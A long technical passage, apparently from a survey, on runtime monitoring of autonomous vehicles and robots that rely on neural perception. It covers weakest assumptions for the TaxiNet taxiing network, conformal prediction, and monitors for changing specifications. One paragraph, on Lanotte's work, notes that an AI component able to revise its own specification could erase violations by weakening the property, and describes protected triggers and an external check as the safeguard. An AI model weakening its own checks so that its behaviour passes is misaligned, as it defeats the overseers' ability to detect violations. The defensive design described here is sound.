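For some assumptions, an ordinary restart is also sound if the property has no past operators. Removing any number of steps from the start of a trace of K must leave a trace that matches some trace of K on the variables that the monitor observes or the property mentions. "Exactly one lamp is on" and "*p* occurs at most once" both meet this condition, so restarting a monitor that assumes either one loses information but produces no wrong verdicts. The alternating cameras don't meet it. Cimatti and colleagues note that restarting an LTL monitor is generally unproblematic without assumptions or past operators.

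Restarting the monitor is also the right choice when the whole system described by K begins again, as when a technician packs a new parachute before the next flight. A mid-air reboot of the drone's software is different because it returns the software to its initial state but does not replace a used parachute. The engineer can include the reboot in K as a transition that resets the software's variables and leaves *d* unchanged, so that the monitor needs no signal to handle the reboot.

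Sometimes the monitor's computer crashes while the vehicle keeps going. The compiled C monitor's state is easy to save because it is a single integer, the number of the current location, which the calling program holds. The program can write this integer to permanent storage after every step and load it after the crash.

By then the saved location is out of date. If the monitor missed three steps, the cameras have changed three times, and continuing from that location would confuse left and right just as the restart did. If a clock shows how many steps were missed, the program can give the monitor that many observations with every value "unknown", provided the engineer generated the monitor with support for unknown values. If the number of missed steps is uncertain, the belief-set monitor can add to each of its two sets everything reachable from that set. Extending the sets this way keeps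 the property's original starting point and any facts that can't change, such as the parachute having fired. A compiled monitor may have no location for the resulting sets.

### Changing the property during a run

Requirements can change while a system is running, for instance when a warehouse robot moves to an area with a lower speed limit. The usual method is to stop the old monitor, then install and start a new one, which loses the history and leaves a gap in monitoring. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) describes a method that changes monitors during the run and keeps their intermediate results. The monitors are automata that a tool generates from a catalogue of specification patterns. The method was more than five times faster than redeploying and restarting the monitors.

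The reset step suggests how a belief-set monitor could do the same. The monitor unites its two sets, removes the variables that belong only to the old property, and keeps the possible states of K. It then advances these states by one step and splits them by the new property and its negation. If the new property has no past operators, the result is the same as if a monitor for it had been running since step 0 and had been reset at this step. If it has past operators, the old monitor may not have recorded the history needed to evaluate them. For example, a monitor for "the robot has been inspected" can't recover an earlier inspection that the old monitor didn't record. The new past variables then have to start as unknown, which is sound but gives less definite verdicts.

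The monitor also needs a rule for obligations that were open when the property changed. Suppose a gate must close within five seconds of a request. Two seconds after a request, the limit changes to three seconds, and the gate closes four seconds after the request. It met the limit that applied when the request arrived but not the one that applied when it closed. If the limit were changed only by resetting the monitor, the monitor would drop the request. This would avoid the conflict, but the monitor would report no violation even if the gate never closed.

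*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) judges each obligation by the version of the property that was active when the obligation arose. In the paper's example, a trigger *u* at time 0 requires the response *v* at time 1, and *v* occurs. If someone changes the required response to *w* at time 1 and the monitor applies the new version to the open obligation, the same events count as a failure, so the outcome depends on when the property was revised as well as on what the system did.

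This matters particularly in Lanotte's setting, where an AI component proposes the revisions. A learned component that could freely rewrite its own specification could remove violations by weakening the property. Lanotte therefore lets the designer protect some triggers and responses from any revision, and a separate program decides whether a proposal takes effect. The program tests each candidate it selects on obligations that arise after the selection. It tests the protected triggers separately, because the overall success rate can be high even when a candidate fails on them.

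Lanotte doesn't specify how a monitor should store its state during a change. One way to follow his rule is to let the old monitor finish its open obligations while the new one handles those that arise after the change. All the time limits in his language are finite, so the old monitor can stop once the last of them has passed. The old monitor might have to run forever if a requirement had no deadline, such as "every request is eventually followed by a release".

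## Deriving the conditions a perception network must meet

For the robot waiting at the gate, the engineer had to guess how many wrong network outputs in a row the assumption should allow. An algorithm can instead use models of the controller and the vehicle to calculate what the rest of the system tolerates, without a model of the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues introduced this approach for camera networks in 2023, adapting Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer's 2002 algorithm for ordinary software components. The algorithm produces a condition on the sequence of network outputs, which a monitor can check while the vehicle runs.

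Researchers rarely state such conditions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, found few explicit assumptions about neural networks. Assumptions about perception appeared less often with safety guarantees than with claims about feasibility or performance, which suggests that many safety analyses take accurate sensing for granted.

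### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The approach divides the system into two parts. M₁ contains the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, which engineers know how to model. M₂ contains the camera and the network. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which dates from the 1980s, derives a property P of the whole system from two separate facts:

1. Every system that contains M₁ and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P, written ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩.
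2. M₂ satisfies A whatever it is connected to, written ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩.

Together, these facts imply that M₁ and M₂, running in parallel, satisfy P. A model checker can establish the first without any information about the network.

Engineers can write A by hand. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework for systems with learned components, they give each component a contract with an assumption and a guarantee written in temporal logic. A trace satisfies the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, so a trace that violates the assumption also satisfies the contract. This was a fault in the drone's implication monitor, but it is not a problem in a proof, where the assumption has to be established separately.

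A handwritten assumption can easily be stricter than necessary and rule out networks that would be safe. The *weakest assumption* avoids this because, for every possible M₂, the whole system satisfies P exactly when M₂ satisfies that assumption. Pasareanu points out in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the slides of a talk about this work, that a network that fails the weakest assumption therefore makes the system unsafe.

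Nobody can prove the second fact for a large network that processes camera images in an open environment. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use a monitor to check A at run time. As soon as the network's outputs violate A, the monitor switches the vehicle to a fail-safe state, for example by handing control to a pilot.

### A model of the taxiing aircraft

The example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to that line in degrees. The safety limits Boeing supplied require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

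The coarsest model divides each quantity into three ranges. The aircraft is at the centre if it is within about 2.7 metres of the line, and otherwise left or right of it. Its heading is straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise left or right. This gives nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands.

| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: right |
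|---|---|---|---|
| left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft starts at the centre with a straight heading and can reach seven true states. The next table gives the effect of each command in each one. The last column shows how many of the nine estimates lead to a safe command.

| True state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right | Safe estimates |
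|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: centre, straight | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 2: left, heading left | off the taxiway | turned too far | 3 | 3 |
| 3: left, straight | 3 | off the taxiway | 4 | 6 |
| 4: centre, heading right | 5 | 1 | turned too far | 6 |
| 5: right, heading right | off the taxiway | 6 | turned too far | 3 |
| 6: right, straight | 6 | 7 | off the taxiway | 6 |
| 7: centre, heading left | 2 | turned too far | 1 | 6 |

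Before looking for an assumption, the researchers checked the model with perfect estimates and found no violations, so any violation in the model must come from wrong estimates. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong, which covers bad light, unfamiliar airports and deliberate attacks on the network without describing any of them.

### Computing the weakest assumption

The algorithm represents M₁ as a labelled transition system, a graph whose transitions carry labels such as "the network estimates centre, straight". The engineer chooses which labels the assumption may mention, either the estimates alone or both the estimates and the true states. The algorithm then has five steps.

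1. It combines M₁ with an automaton for the violated property, which enters an error state when the aircraft breaks a limit. It hides all labels that the assumption may not mention.
2. It propagates the error backwards. If a hidden transition or a change of the true state leads to the error state, the state before it becomes an error state too.
3. It makes the graph deterministic by grouping the states that the same visible sequence can reach. If any state in a group is an error state, the whole group counts as one.
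4. It completes the graph. Wherever a visible label has no transition, because M₁ never behaves that way, the algorithm adds a transition to a new state that allows everything.
5. It removes the error state and all transitions into it. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption for the chosen labels.

The second step traces the accident back to the last moment when the network could have prevented it. In true state 2, the estimate "centre, straight" makes the controller go straight, and the aircraft then leaves the taxiway. The network cannot affect the command or the movement after it produces the estimate, so the algorithm makes the estimate the forbidden transition.

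The 2002 algorithm propagated errors only over hidden transitions. If applied to the aircraft model with visible true states, it could have produced an assumption that avoids the accident by ruling out the aircraft's movement. The 2023 version also propagates errors over changes of the true state, because a network determines its estimates but can't block those changes.

To build a monitor, the researchers keep the error state that existed before the last step and treat any transition into it as a signal to abort.

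### A safe and an unsafe sequence of estimates

Both of the following runs begin with the aircraft at the centre and heading straight, but the network estimates that it is heading right.

| Run | Estimate | True state | Network's estimate | Command | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | first | 1: centre, straight | centre, heading right | turn left | allows it |
| safe | second | 2: left, heading left | left, heading left | turn right | allows it |
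| safe | third | 3: left, straight | left, straight | turn right | allows it |
| safe | fourth | 4: centre, heading right | centre, heading right | turn left | allows it |
| unsafe | first | 1: centre, straight | centre, heading right | turn left | allows it |
| unsafe | second | 2: left, heading left | centre, straight | none | aborts |

In the safe run, the network recovers at once and the aircraft is back in state 1 after four commands. In the unsafe run, the second estimate would send the aircraft straight ahead and off the taxiway, so the monitor aborts before the controller can act on it.

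The estimate that causes the abort, "centre, straight", would have been correct one step earlier. No single estimate is forbidden everywhere, so the condition has to cover sequences of estimates. Many wrong estimates are harmless. From state 1 the monitor allows all nine estimates, and a network that kept reporting "left, heading right" from there would keep the aircraft on the centre line for ever, because the controller responds to that estimate by going straight.

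### What hiding the true state costs

The monitor in these runs receives only the estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that an assumption with fewer visible labels never allows a sequence that one with more labels would forbid. This follows from the third step of the algorithm. When several true states fit the same estimates, the monitor must forbid every estimate that would be dangerous in any of them, and in the worst case it must forbid everything.

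For TaxiNet, the monitor loses no information when the true state is hidden, because it can still track the aircraft's position in the model. Its starting point is exact, each estimate determines the command, and each command determines the next true state. The monitor's seven states therefore correspond to the seven true states in the table.

The estimates that the monitor must forbid depend on what is known about the aircraft's starting state. If the aircraft may begin in state 1 (straight ahead at the centre) or state 3 (straight ahead on the left), the monitor must forbid every estimate that leads to a left turn, because a left turn is safe from the centre but not from the left. If the aircraft may begin in state 2 or state 5, the monitor must forbid all nine estimates, because only a right turn is safe in state 2 and only a left turn is safe in state 5. A monitor with access to the true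 state would allow the three safe estimates in either state.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports this problem on a TaxiNet benchmark with 16 states. The paper tests several shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions. One tracks the set of states the aircraft could be in and permits only actions that are safe for all of them. Every set it could reach contained states with conflicting requirements, and it blocked almost every run from the first step. Shields that also weighed how probable each state was let more runs continue, but without certainty that the permitted actions were safe. The most cautious of these, at the setting with the fewest failures, still let the aircraft fail in 25.5% of 20-step runs and blocked every action at some point in another 21.5%.

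An extra sensor can remove some of this ambiguity if, like the gate's contact switch, it works independently of the camera.

### Size of the monitor and frequency of aborts

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with finer divisions of the distance from the centre line, keeping the three ranges for the heading. They ran it on a laptop.

| Distance ranges | Possible estimates | States of M₁ | States of the monitor | Time (seconds) |
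|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.098 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.397 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.919 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.529 |

The monitor always has two fewer states than there are possible estimates. This fits the dynamics, since the aircraft can never be in the leftmost range heading right or in the rightmost range heading left. A monitor with 301 states is small enough for any on-board computer. Computation time is more of a concern. Between the last two rows, M₁ grew about fourfold and the time grew 28-fold, and a model with speed, wind and finer headings would have far more states.

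A monitor could keep the aircraft safe by aborting constantly, so the researchers estimated how often this one would abort. They had run TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it mistook each range for each of the others. They added these error rates to the model and used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that the estimates break the assumption within a given number of steps. They did this for two versions of the network. For both, the probability tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, but it grows much more slowly for the more accurate version.

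The early part of such a curve can be computed from the one set of error rates in the published code. The monitor can't abort on the first estimate, because all nine possible estimates are safe at that point. It has aborted by the second estimate in about 8% of runs, by the fifth in 27% and by the tenth in 49%. At that rate the aircraft would seldom complete a long taxi route. Most of the early aborts begin when the network misclassifies a straight heading as a left one, which happens 30% of the time. The controller then turns right and puts the aircraft in state 5, where only three estimates are safe.

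These percentages depend on the images being representative and the conditions staying the same. The guarantee holds without these assumptions because it covers every possible sequence of estimates. If the light gets worse, the aircraft will abort more often, but in the model it will still stay on the taxiway.

A designer can reduce aborts by filtering the images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) extracted rules from TaxiNet's internal activations that indicate when an estimate is likely to be wrong. If an image fails this check, the system takes another, and it aborts only after repeated failures. About 82% of the test images passed, and on those the network classified the heading correctly 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all images. The modelled probability of leaving the taxiway also fell.

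Another option is to change the controller. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that is safe with perfect perception and looks for a replacement that stays safe despite the network's actual errors. The replacement should change the system's behaviour as little as possible, because otherwise a controller that always brakes would count as a solution.

### Local specifications for training and testing

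Testing a network against the weakest assumption requires sequences of images, but most test sets consist of single images, each labelled with the true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive *local specifications*, which list the acceptable outputs for each true state.

A second algorithm reads them off the version of the graph that includes the true states. For each state with a transition to the error state, it collects the estimates that lead there. All other estimates are acceptable for the true state that the aircraft has just entered. For state 5, the result is:

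If the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, the network must output "centre, heading right", "right, straight" or "right, heading right".

In the original units, the condition applies when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line and its heading is 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right. If a network meets all the local specifications, it also satisfies the weakest assumption over estimates and true states. The converse need not hold, because a local specification applies to every image of a true state, whatever happened before.

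Local specifications can distinguish networks or situations that have the same ordinary accuracy. If errors in position and heading are independent, as in the researchers' model, the published error rates imply that the network gets both values right in about 31% of cases in each of states 2 and 5. But its estimate is safe in 97% of cases in state 2 and only 74% in state 5. In state 2, where the aircraft is on the left, the network usually mistakes the position for the centre but recognises the heading, so the controller still turns right. In state 5, where the aircraft is on the right, the network often gets the heading wrong, which is the error that matters for safety there. A developer who wants fewer aborts should therefore collect more images of aircraft that are on the right and heading right.

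The same specifications could relax the training objective, so that a network doesn't have to learn distinctions that don't affect safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues left this for future work, but reported that Boeing was using the specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

### Assumptions that remain in the controller and vehicle models

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the network but several about the rest of the system. The aircraft must start at the centre of the taxiway, heading straight. The controller must receive one estimate per step and carry out the command from the table, and the aircraft must then move exactly as the model predicts, without wind, skidding or delay. The fail-safe state must also be safe, but the model ends when the monitor aborts and does not cover what happens next. If the monitor aborts in state 2, the aircraft is on the left and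 heading left, so it has to stop or change direction before it reaches the edge.

The division into ranges is an assumption too. In the model, an aircraft in state 6 that goes straight stays in state 6 for ever. But "straight" includes any heading up to about 11.7 degrees from the centre line. A real aircraft 7 metres to the right of the line and heading 10 degrees to the right would cross the 8-metre limit in less than 6 metres, although the monitor would have allowed every estimate. Dividing the distance into 101 ranges doesn't solve this, because the heading still has only three. For the guarantee to hold for the physical aircraft, the model would have to include every movement possible from anywhere within a range. It would then no longer be deterministic, and hiding the true state would start to have a drawback.

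If one of these assumptions is false, the monitor can miss an accident. Suppose the aircraft starts in state 3, on the left, instead of state 1. The network wrongly estimates "centre, heading right" and the controller turns left. A left turn is safe from state 1, so the monitor allows it, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The monitor can also abort unnecessarily. After a right turn from state 3, the aircraft is in state 4 and can safely go straight, but the monitor would abort because its position corresponds to state 5, where going straight is unsafe.

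This monitor has no equivalent of the out-of-model verdict to signal that the vehicle model is false. The researchers allowed the network to output anything at any time, so no sequence of estimates can contradict the aircraft model. This assumption makes the guarantee strong, but it also means that the estimates provide no evidence of where the aircraft is.

A separate monitor can check the vehicle model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) starts from a model proved safe and generates a monitor that checks whether the real system still behaves as the model allows, even if sensors show only part of its state. When the check fails, a fallback controller takes over, and the paper's proof also covers this reaction. For the taxiing aircraft, such a monitor would need measurements of the movement itself, for example from wheel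 sensors or satellite navigation. Zheng and colleagues add that the validity of any such monitor depends on the step that turns physical measurements into symbols such as "left" or "straight".

### Separate perception models for each environmental condition

No realistic camera network satisfies even the weakest assumption, so a designer wants to know how likely an accident is and under which conditions. The 2023 error rates are only averages over all the images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network recognised the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For dark images in which the aircraft was at the centre and heading straight, the network output "centre, heading left" 621 times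 and the correct answer only 499 times.

Their method builds a separate table of error rates for each condition and combines each with the same models of the controller and the aircraft. A *scenario* is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, the method computes a summary with two parts:

- a vector **b**, which gives the probability of an error during the scenario for each starting state,
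- a matrix **A**, which gives the probability of ending in each safe state for each starting state.

If **x** contains the probabilities of the starting states, the probability of an error is **x** · **b**. For two scenarios in a row, the combined error vector is **b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂, because the system either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second.

Watson and colleagues illustrate the summary of a scenario with an example that has two safe states. From the first state, the system reaches an error with probability 0.2, ends in the first state with probability 0.6 and ends in the second with probability 0.2. From the second state, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the scenario occurs twice, the probability of an error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 from the first state and 0.21 from the second.

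The designer can also work backwards from a risk limit to a starting condition. If the limit is an error probability of 0.25 over both scenarios, the system may start in the first state with a probability of up to about 0.31. This is the least restrictive starting condition that keeps the risk within the limit. It resembles the weakest assumption, but it restricts where the vehicle starts instead of what the network outputs.

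Each TaxiNet scenario lasted 20 steps. The table gives the highest error probability over two scenarios for any start that meets the condition at the top of the column.

| Lighting | At least 90% likely to start at the centre, heading straight | At least 90% likely to start on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
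| dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% is about ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for the dark. A designer who saw only the pooled figure might reject the system, or let it operate at night. The separate figures suggest allowing it only in good light until the network improves.

The second case study was a simulated model race car that navigates by laser scanner. The scenarios were left turns, right turns and straights. From a good start, the error probability was up to 33.8% over four left turns, compared with 6.9% over four right turns and zero over four straights. The car might therefore be acceptable on a clockwise track but not on an anticlockwise one.

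Designers often can't predict the order of conditions. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove an *acceleration rule*. Suppose that a condition on the start limits the error probability of every scenario to ε, and that the condition holds again after each scenario the system survives. Then the probability of an error over *k* scenarios, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

For the aircraft in any mixture of bright and dark, they found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten, so it has little practical use. In bright light alone, a stricter condition on the start gives ε = 0.01 and a bound of just under 10% for ten scenarios. For the race car, ε is 0.13 on tracks of right turns and straights, and 0.74 if left turns can also occur.

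The summaries took 80 seconds to compute for the aircraft and 361 seconds for the car. The researchers had to compute them only once. All the forward results for both systems then took less than 0.2 seconds. Analysing a sequence of 64 bright scenarios as a single large model in PRISM took 482 seconds.

The results are probabilities calculated from a model, and Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute values too seriously because the vehicle models are so simple. An expert must also name the conditions in advance and supply images for each. Dusk, or a wet taxiway in bright light, would need its own data, and the researchers leave gradual changes in conditions for future work.

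The calculation also assumes that the network's errors depend only on the condition and the current state, so each estimate is drawn independently from the table. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes one error may cause errors for many steps. If the aircraft can recover from one error but not from two, as in state 2, repeated errors make an accident more likely than calculated. The monitor based on the weakest assumption avoids this problem because it allows for any pattern of errors, including the same one at every step.

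## Turning network outputs into propositions

The monitor for the taxiing aircraft does not need the network's estimates to be correct, because it uses each one only to predict the controller's next command. Most temporal monitors, however, treat a network's output as an observation of the world. For example, checking the rule "the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead" requires the proposition *pedestrian*, which a network supplies on a car that relies on cameras. Some of these observations will be wrong.

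### Why a wrong reading does more harm than a missing one

A missing reading removes no states from the belief sets, so a verdict may come later but will still be correct. A wrong reading removes every state that disagrees with it, including the actual one. If other states remain, the monitor can reach a false conclusion. If none remain, it outputs "out-of-model" although the assumption is true.

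Both can happen in a single run. In the earlier example of the drone with one parachute, the parachute fires at most once under K, and the property is "the parachute never fires". This time a camera network reports when the parachute fires, and at step 1 it mistakes a white bird for the parachute.

| Step | Parachute | Network's label | Verdict from the labels | Verdict if the reading at step 1 is missing |
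|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not firing | not firing | ? | ? |
| 1 | not firing | firing | false | ? |
| 2 | not firing | not firing | false | ? |
| 3 | firing | firing | out-of-model | false |

With the wrong label, the monitor reports a violation two steps early and then rejects a true assumption when the parachute really fires. If the operator resets the monitor at step 2, it outputs "true" even though the parachute is still packed. This happens because K rules out a second firing. With the missing reading, the monitor outputs "false" at the right step.

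A gap in the event record is harmless only if the monitor accounts for it. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor can miss a violation, or report one that never happened, if it treats an incomplete record as complete.

Ferguson and colleagues define *corruption* as the replacement of one state in the record by another. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a verdict *trustworthy* if it is guaranteed correct despite a given kind of change to the record. They show that a verdict that withstands one such change withstands any number. Few verdicts withstand corruption. For example, "true" for F *docked* does not, since one false report of docking is enough to produce it. If any reading at any step may be wrong, an engineer can conclude from the record only how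 many steps have passed. To conclude more, the engineer needs a limit on how often the network errs.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction provides such a limit. Instead of the single most probable label, the classifier outputs a *prediction set* of labels, which contains the correct one with a probability that the engineer chooses. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) describes the usual version, which keeps the data for calibration separate from the data for training. For an error rate α, the procedure is as follows:

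1. Train the network and set aside *n* labelled examples that it has not seen.
2. Give each of these calibration examples a score that is high when the network did badly, such as one minus the probability that it assigned to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each label would have if it were correct, and include every label whose score is at most the threshold.

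If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the *k* smallest is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This bound holds regardless of the network's quality, but a poor network produces larger sets.

For example, 99 calibration images and α = 10% give *k* = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7, and the network assigns a new image the probabilities 0.6 for a pedestrian, 0.35 for a cyclist and 0.05 for an empty road. The scores are 0.4, 0.65 and 0.95, so the prediction set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

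Since the observations of Cimatti and colleagues are formulas, this set can enter the monitor as a disjunction:

(*pedestrian* ∧ ¬*cyclist*) ∨ (¬*pedestrian* ∧ *cyclist*)

If the car has to brake for both, the monitor can conclude that the car must brake now. If the rule covers only pedestrians, the monitor cannot determine whether the car must brake. A set with all three labels excludes nothing, so it has the same effect as a missing reading. In the parachute example, a set containing both labels at step 1 would have produced the verdicts in the last column.

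A prediction set can also be empty, when no label scores below the threshold. Its disjunction is then the formula "false", which would empty both belief sets and produce a spurious out-of-model verdict. The engineer should replace "false" with "true" in this case. The replacement only adds labels, so the guarantee still holds.

### From one step to a whole run

The guarantee covers one image, but a temporal verdict depends on every reading so far. If K is true, the monitor's conclusions are sure to be correct only when every prediction set in the run contains the correct label. The engineer therefore needs the probability that they all do.

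Let *Eᵢ* be the event that the set at step *i* omits the correct label. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so over *N* steps

P(*E*₁ or … or *E*_N) ≤ P(*E*₁) + … + P(*E*_N) ≤ *N*α.

The *union bound* therefore gives a probability of at least 1 − *N*α that all *N* sets are correct. Over 100 steps, the bound is 90% if the error rate is 0.1% per step. If the error rate is 1% per step, the bound is 0%, so it guarantees nothing.

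The true probability may be much higher. If the errors were independent and occurred at exactly 1% of steps, about 37% of 100-step runs would have no errors. If the errors all fell in the same few runs, up to 99% of runs could be free of them. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every run contains exactly one error. Errors on consecutive images probably cluster, but the bound does not account for this.

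Low error rates also require a lot of data. With fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration examples, *k* is larger than *n* and the prediction set has to include every label. An error rate of 0.1% requires 999 examples. A one-hour drive with ten images per second has 36,000 steps, so a 90% guarantee for the whole drive would require 359,999 examples. Even with enough data, the sets may be so large at this error rate that the monitor rarely reaches a verdict.

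The engineer can avoid the sum by calibrating on whole runs. A run's score is then its worst score at any step, and the resulting threshold covers all steps of a new run at once with probability 1 − α. In principle, nine calibration runs are enough for 90% if they are as long as the new one. However, the sets are larger than those calibrated on single images, because the threshold has to cover the worst step of a run.

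In either form, the guarantee is an average over runs and does not apply to each verdict separately. With a 90% guarantee, one run in ten may contain a wrong reading. If the monitor reports a violation in only 5% of runs, all of those reports could be false without breaking the guarantee.

### The condition on the data and what breaks it

The ranking argument requires the calibration examples and the new example to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but even ten thousand frames from a single drive do not, because they resemble each other far more than they resemble a frame from tomorrow's drive. To address this, an engineer can take one random frame from each of many drives, or treat each drive as one example.

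A *distribution shift* is a change in the source of the data after calibration. The guarantee then no longer holds, but the prediction sets give no sign of this. TaxiNet, for example, recognised the heading far less often in dark images than in bright ones. A threshold calibrated by day would probably be too low at night, so the sets would omit the correct heading more often than α allows, and the union bound would multiply an unknown error rate. The monitor can also cause a shift. If its alarms make the car brake, the car will meet situations that are missing from drives recorded without the monitor.

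Robust versions of conformal prediction enlarge the prediction sets to allow for distribution shift up to a stated size, and the engineer has to assume that the actual shift stays within it. Adaptive versions adjust the threshold after observing errors, but this requires correct labels, which a vehicle on the road seldom receives.

### Propositions from distances between embeddings

Even with conformal prediction, each proposition needs a detector. If a new rule mentions "the gripper is holding the object", someone has to build and train one. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use reference images instead. A pretrained encoder turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. The engineer supplies images that show the concept,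 and the proposition holds when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) combines such propositions with the usual temporal operators.

In one of the researchers' examples, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four steps the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. "The object is never grasped" fails at the fourth step because the distance exceeds ε, and the gripper is in fact holding the object at that step.

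Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to choose ε from labelled runs. The first maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of actual occurrences that the monitor detects). The second uses conformal calibration on whole demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the task. Each demonstration's score is the largest distance among the frames in which the concept holds, and ε is the *k*-th smallest of these scores. If a new demonstration is exchangeable with the calibration demonstrations, the monitor will, with probability at least 1 − α, detect the concept in all the frames where it holds.

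This guarantee limits missed detections but not false ones. A belief-set monitor could therefore accept a distance above ε as "the concept does not hold", but it would have to treat a distance below ε as a missing reading. The guarantee is useful for "never enter zone *C*", where it limits the entries that go unnoticed, but for "eventually reach *A*" it limits the wrong kind of error, because a single false detection makes the monitor report success.

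The researchers used α = 10% in all their experiments. In a simulation of a car that drives to goals, the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching *A* from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, so about a fifth of the frames counted as arrivals were wrong. For the zone to avoid, where missed detections matter most, recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. For a simulated robot arm's grasp, recall fell from 0.999 to 0.883. A conformal threshold is set for the level the engineer chose, so it can be less cautious than the F1 threshold when the F1 threshold already does better than that level.

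The next table gives the main results with the F1 threshold.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| simulated car, 100 runs | the true state | F1 of 0.80 to 0.85 for reaching and avoiding; "*A*, then *B*" correct in every test run |
| simulated robot arms, three tasks | two methods that detect unusual embeddings | average F1 of 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 |
| recordings of real robot arms, five episodes | Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images | average F1 of 0.813, against 0.390; order of phases correct in four episodes |

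With the conformal threshold, the average for the simulated arms was 0.789, no better than the stronger of the two comparison methods. On the hardest task, sorting blocks by colour, no method reached 0.6. The evidence from real robots is limited to five episodes, and the researchers took the correct answers from the gripper's position signal, which a monitor could have read directly. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. ETL got the order wrong in an episode whose phases had overlapping embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a general limitation, since the method works only if the encoder separates the concepts in the rule.

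### Certified bounds for formulas that change

ETL calibrates each proposition separately. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, by researchers at Toyota and ETH Zürich, describes a monitor that needs only one calibration for a family of formulas. An operator can switch to another formula in the family without retraining or recalibrating.

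The monitor computes margins instead of yes-or-no labels. If the rule requires 1 metre of clearance and a pedestrian is 3 metres away, the margin is 2 metres, and a negative margin means a violation. The margin of "always clear during the last four steps" is the smallest margin in that period, and the margin of "clear at least once" is the largest. Joining two conditions with "and" gives the smaller of their margins, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

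A network estimates the margins from images. The researchers measure how far it overestimates them on the calibration runs and derive a radius *q* by the conformal method. The estimate minus *q* is a lower bound on the true margin. The monitor certifies the step as safe if this bound is at least zero and outputs "uncertain" otherwise. A belief-set monitor could treat a certificate as the observation "the proposition holds" and "uncertain" as a missing reading.

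One calibration is enough for all formulas in the family because taking a minimum or maximum preserves lower bounds. If every basic margin is at least as large as its bound, the smaller of two margins is at least the smaller of their bounds, and the same is true of the larger. So if the bounds on the basic margins are correct, the bounds for all the formulas are too, and no union bound over formulas is needed. The researchers can also recompute *q* from the stored errors for the formula in use, which gives a smaller radius but a guarantee for that formula only.

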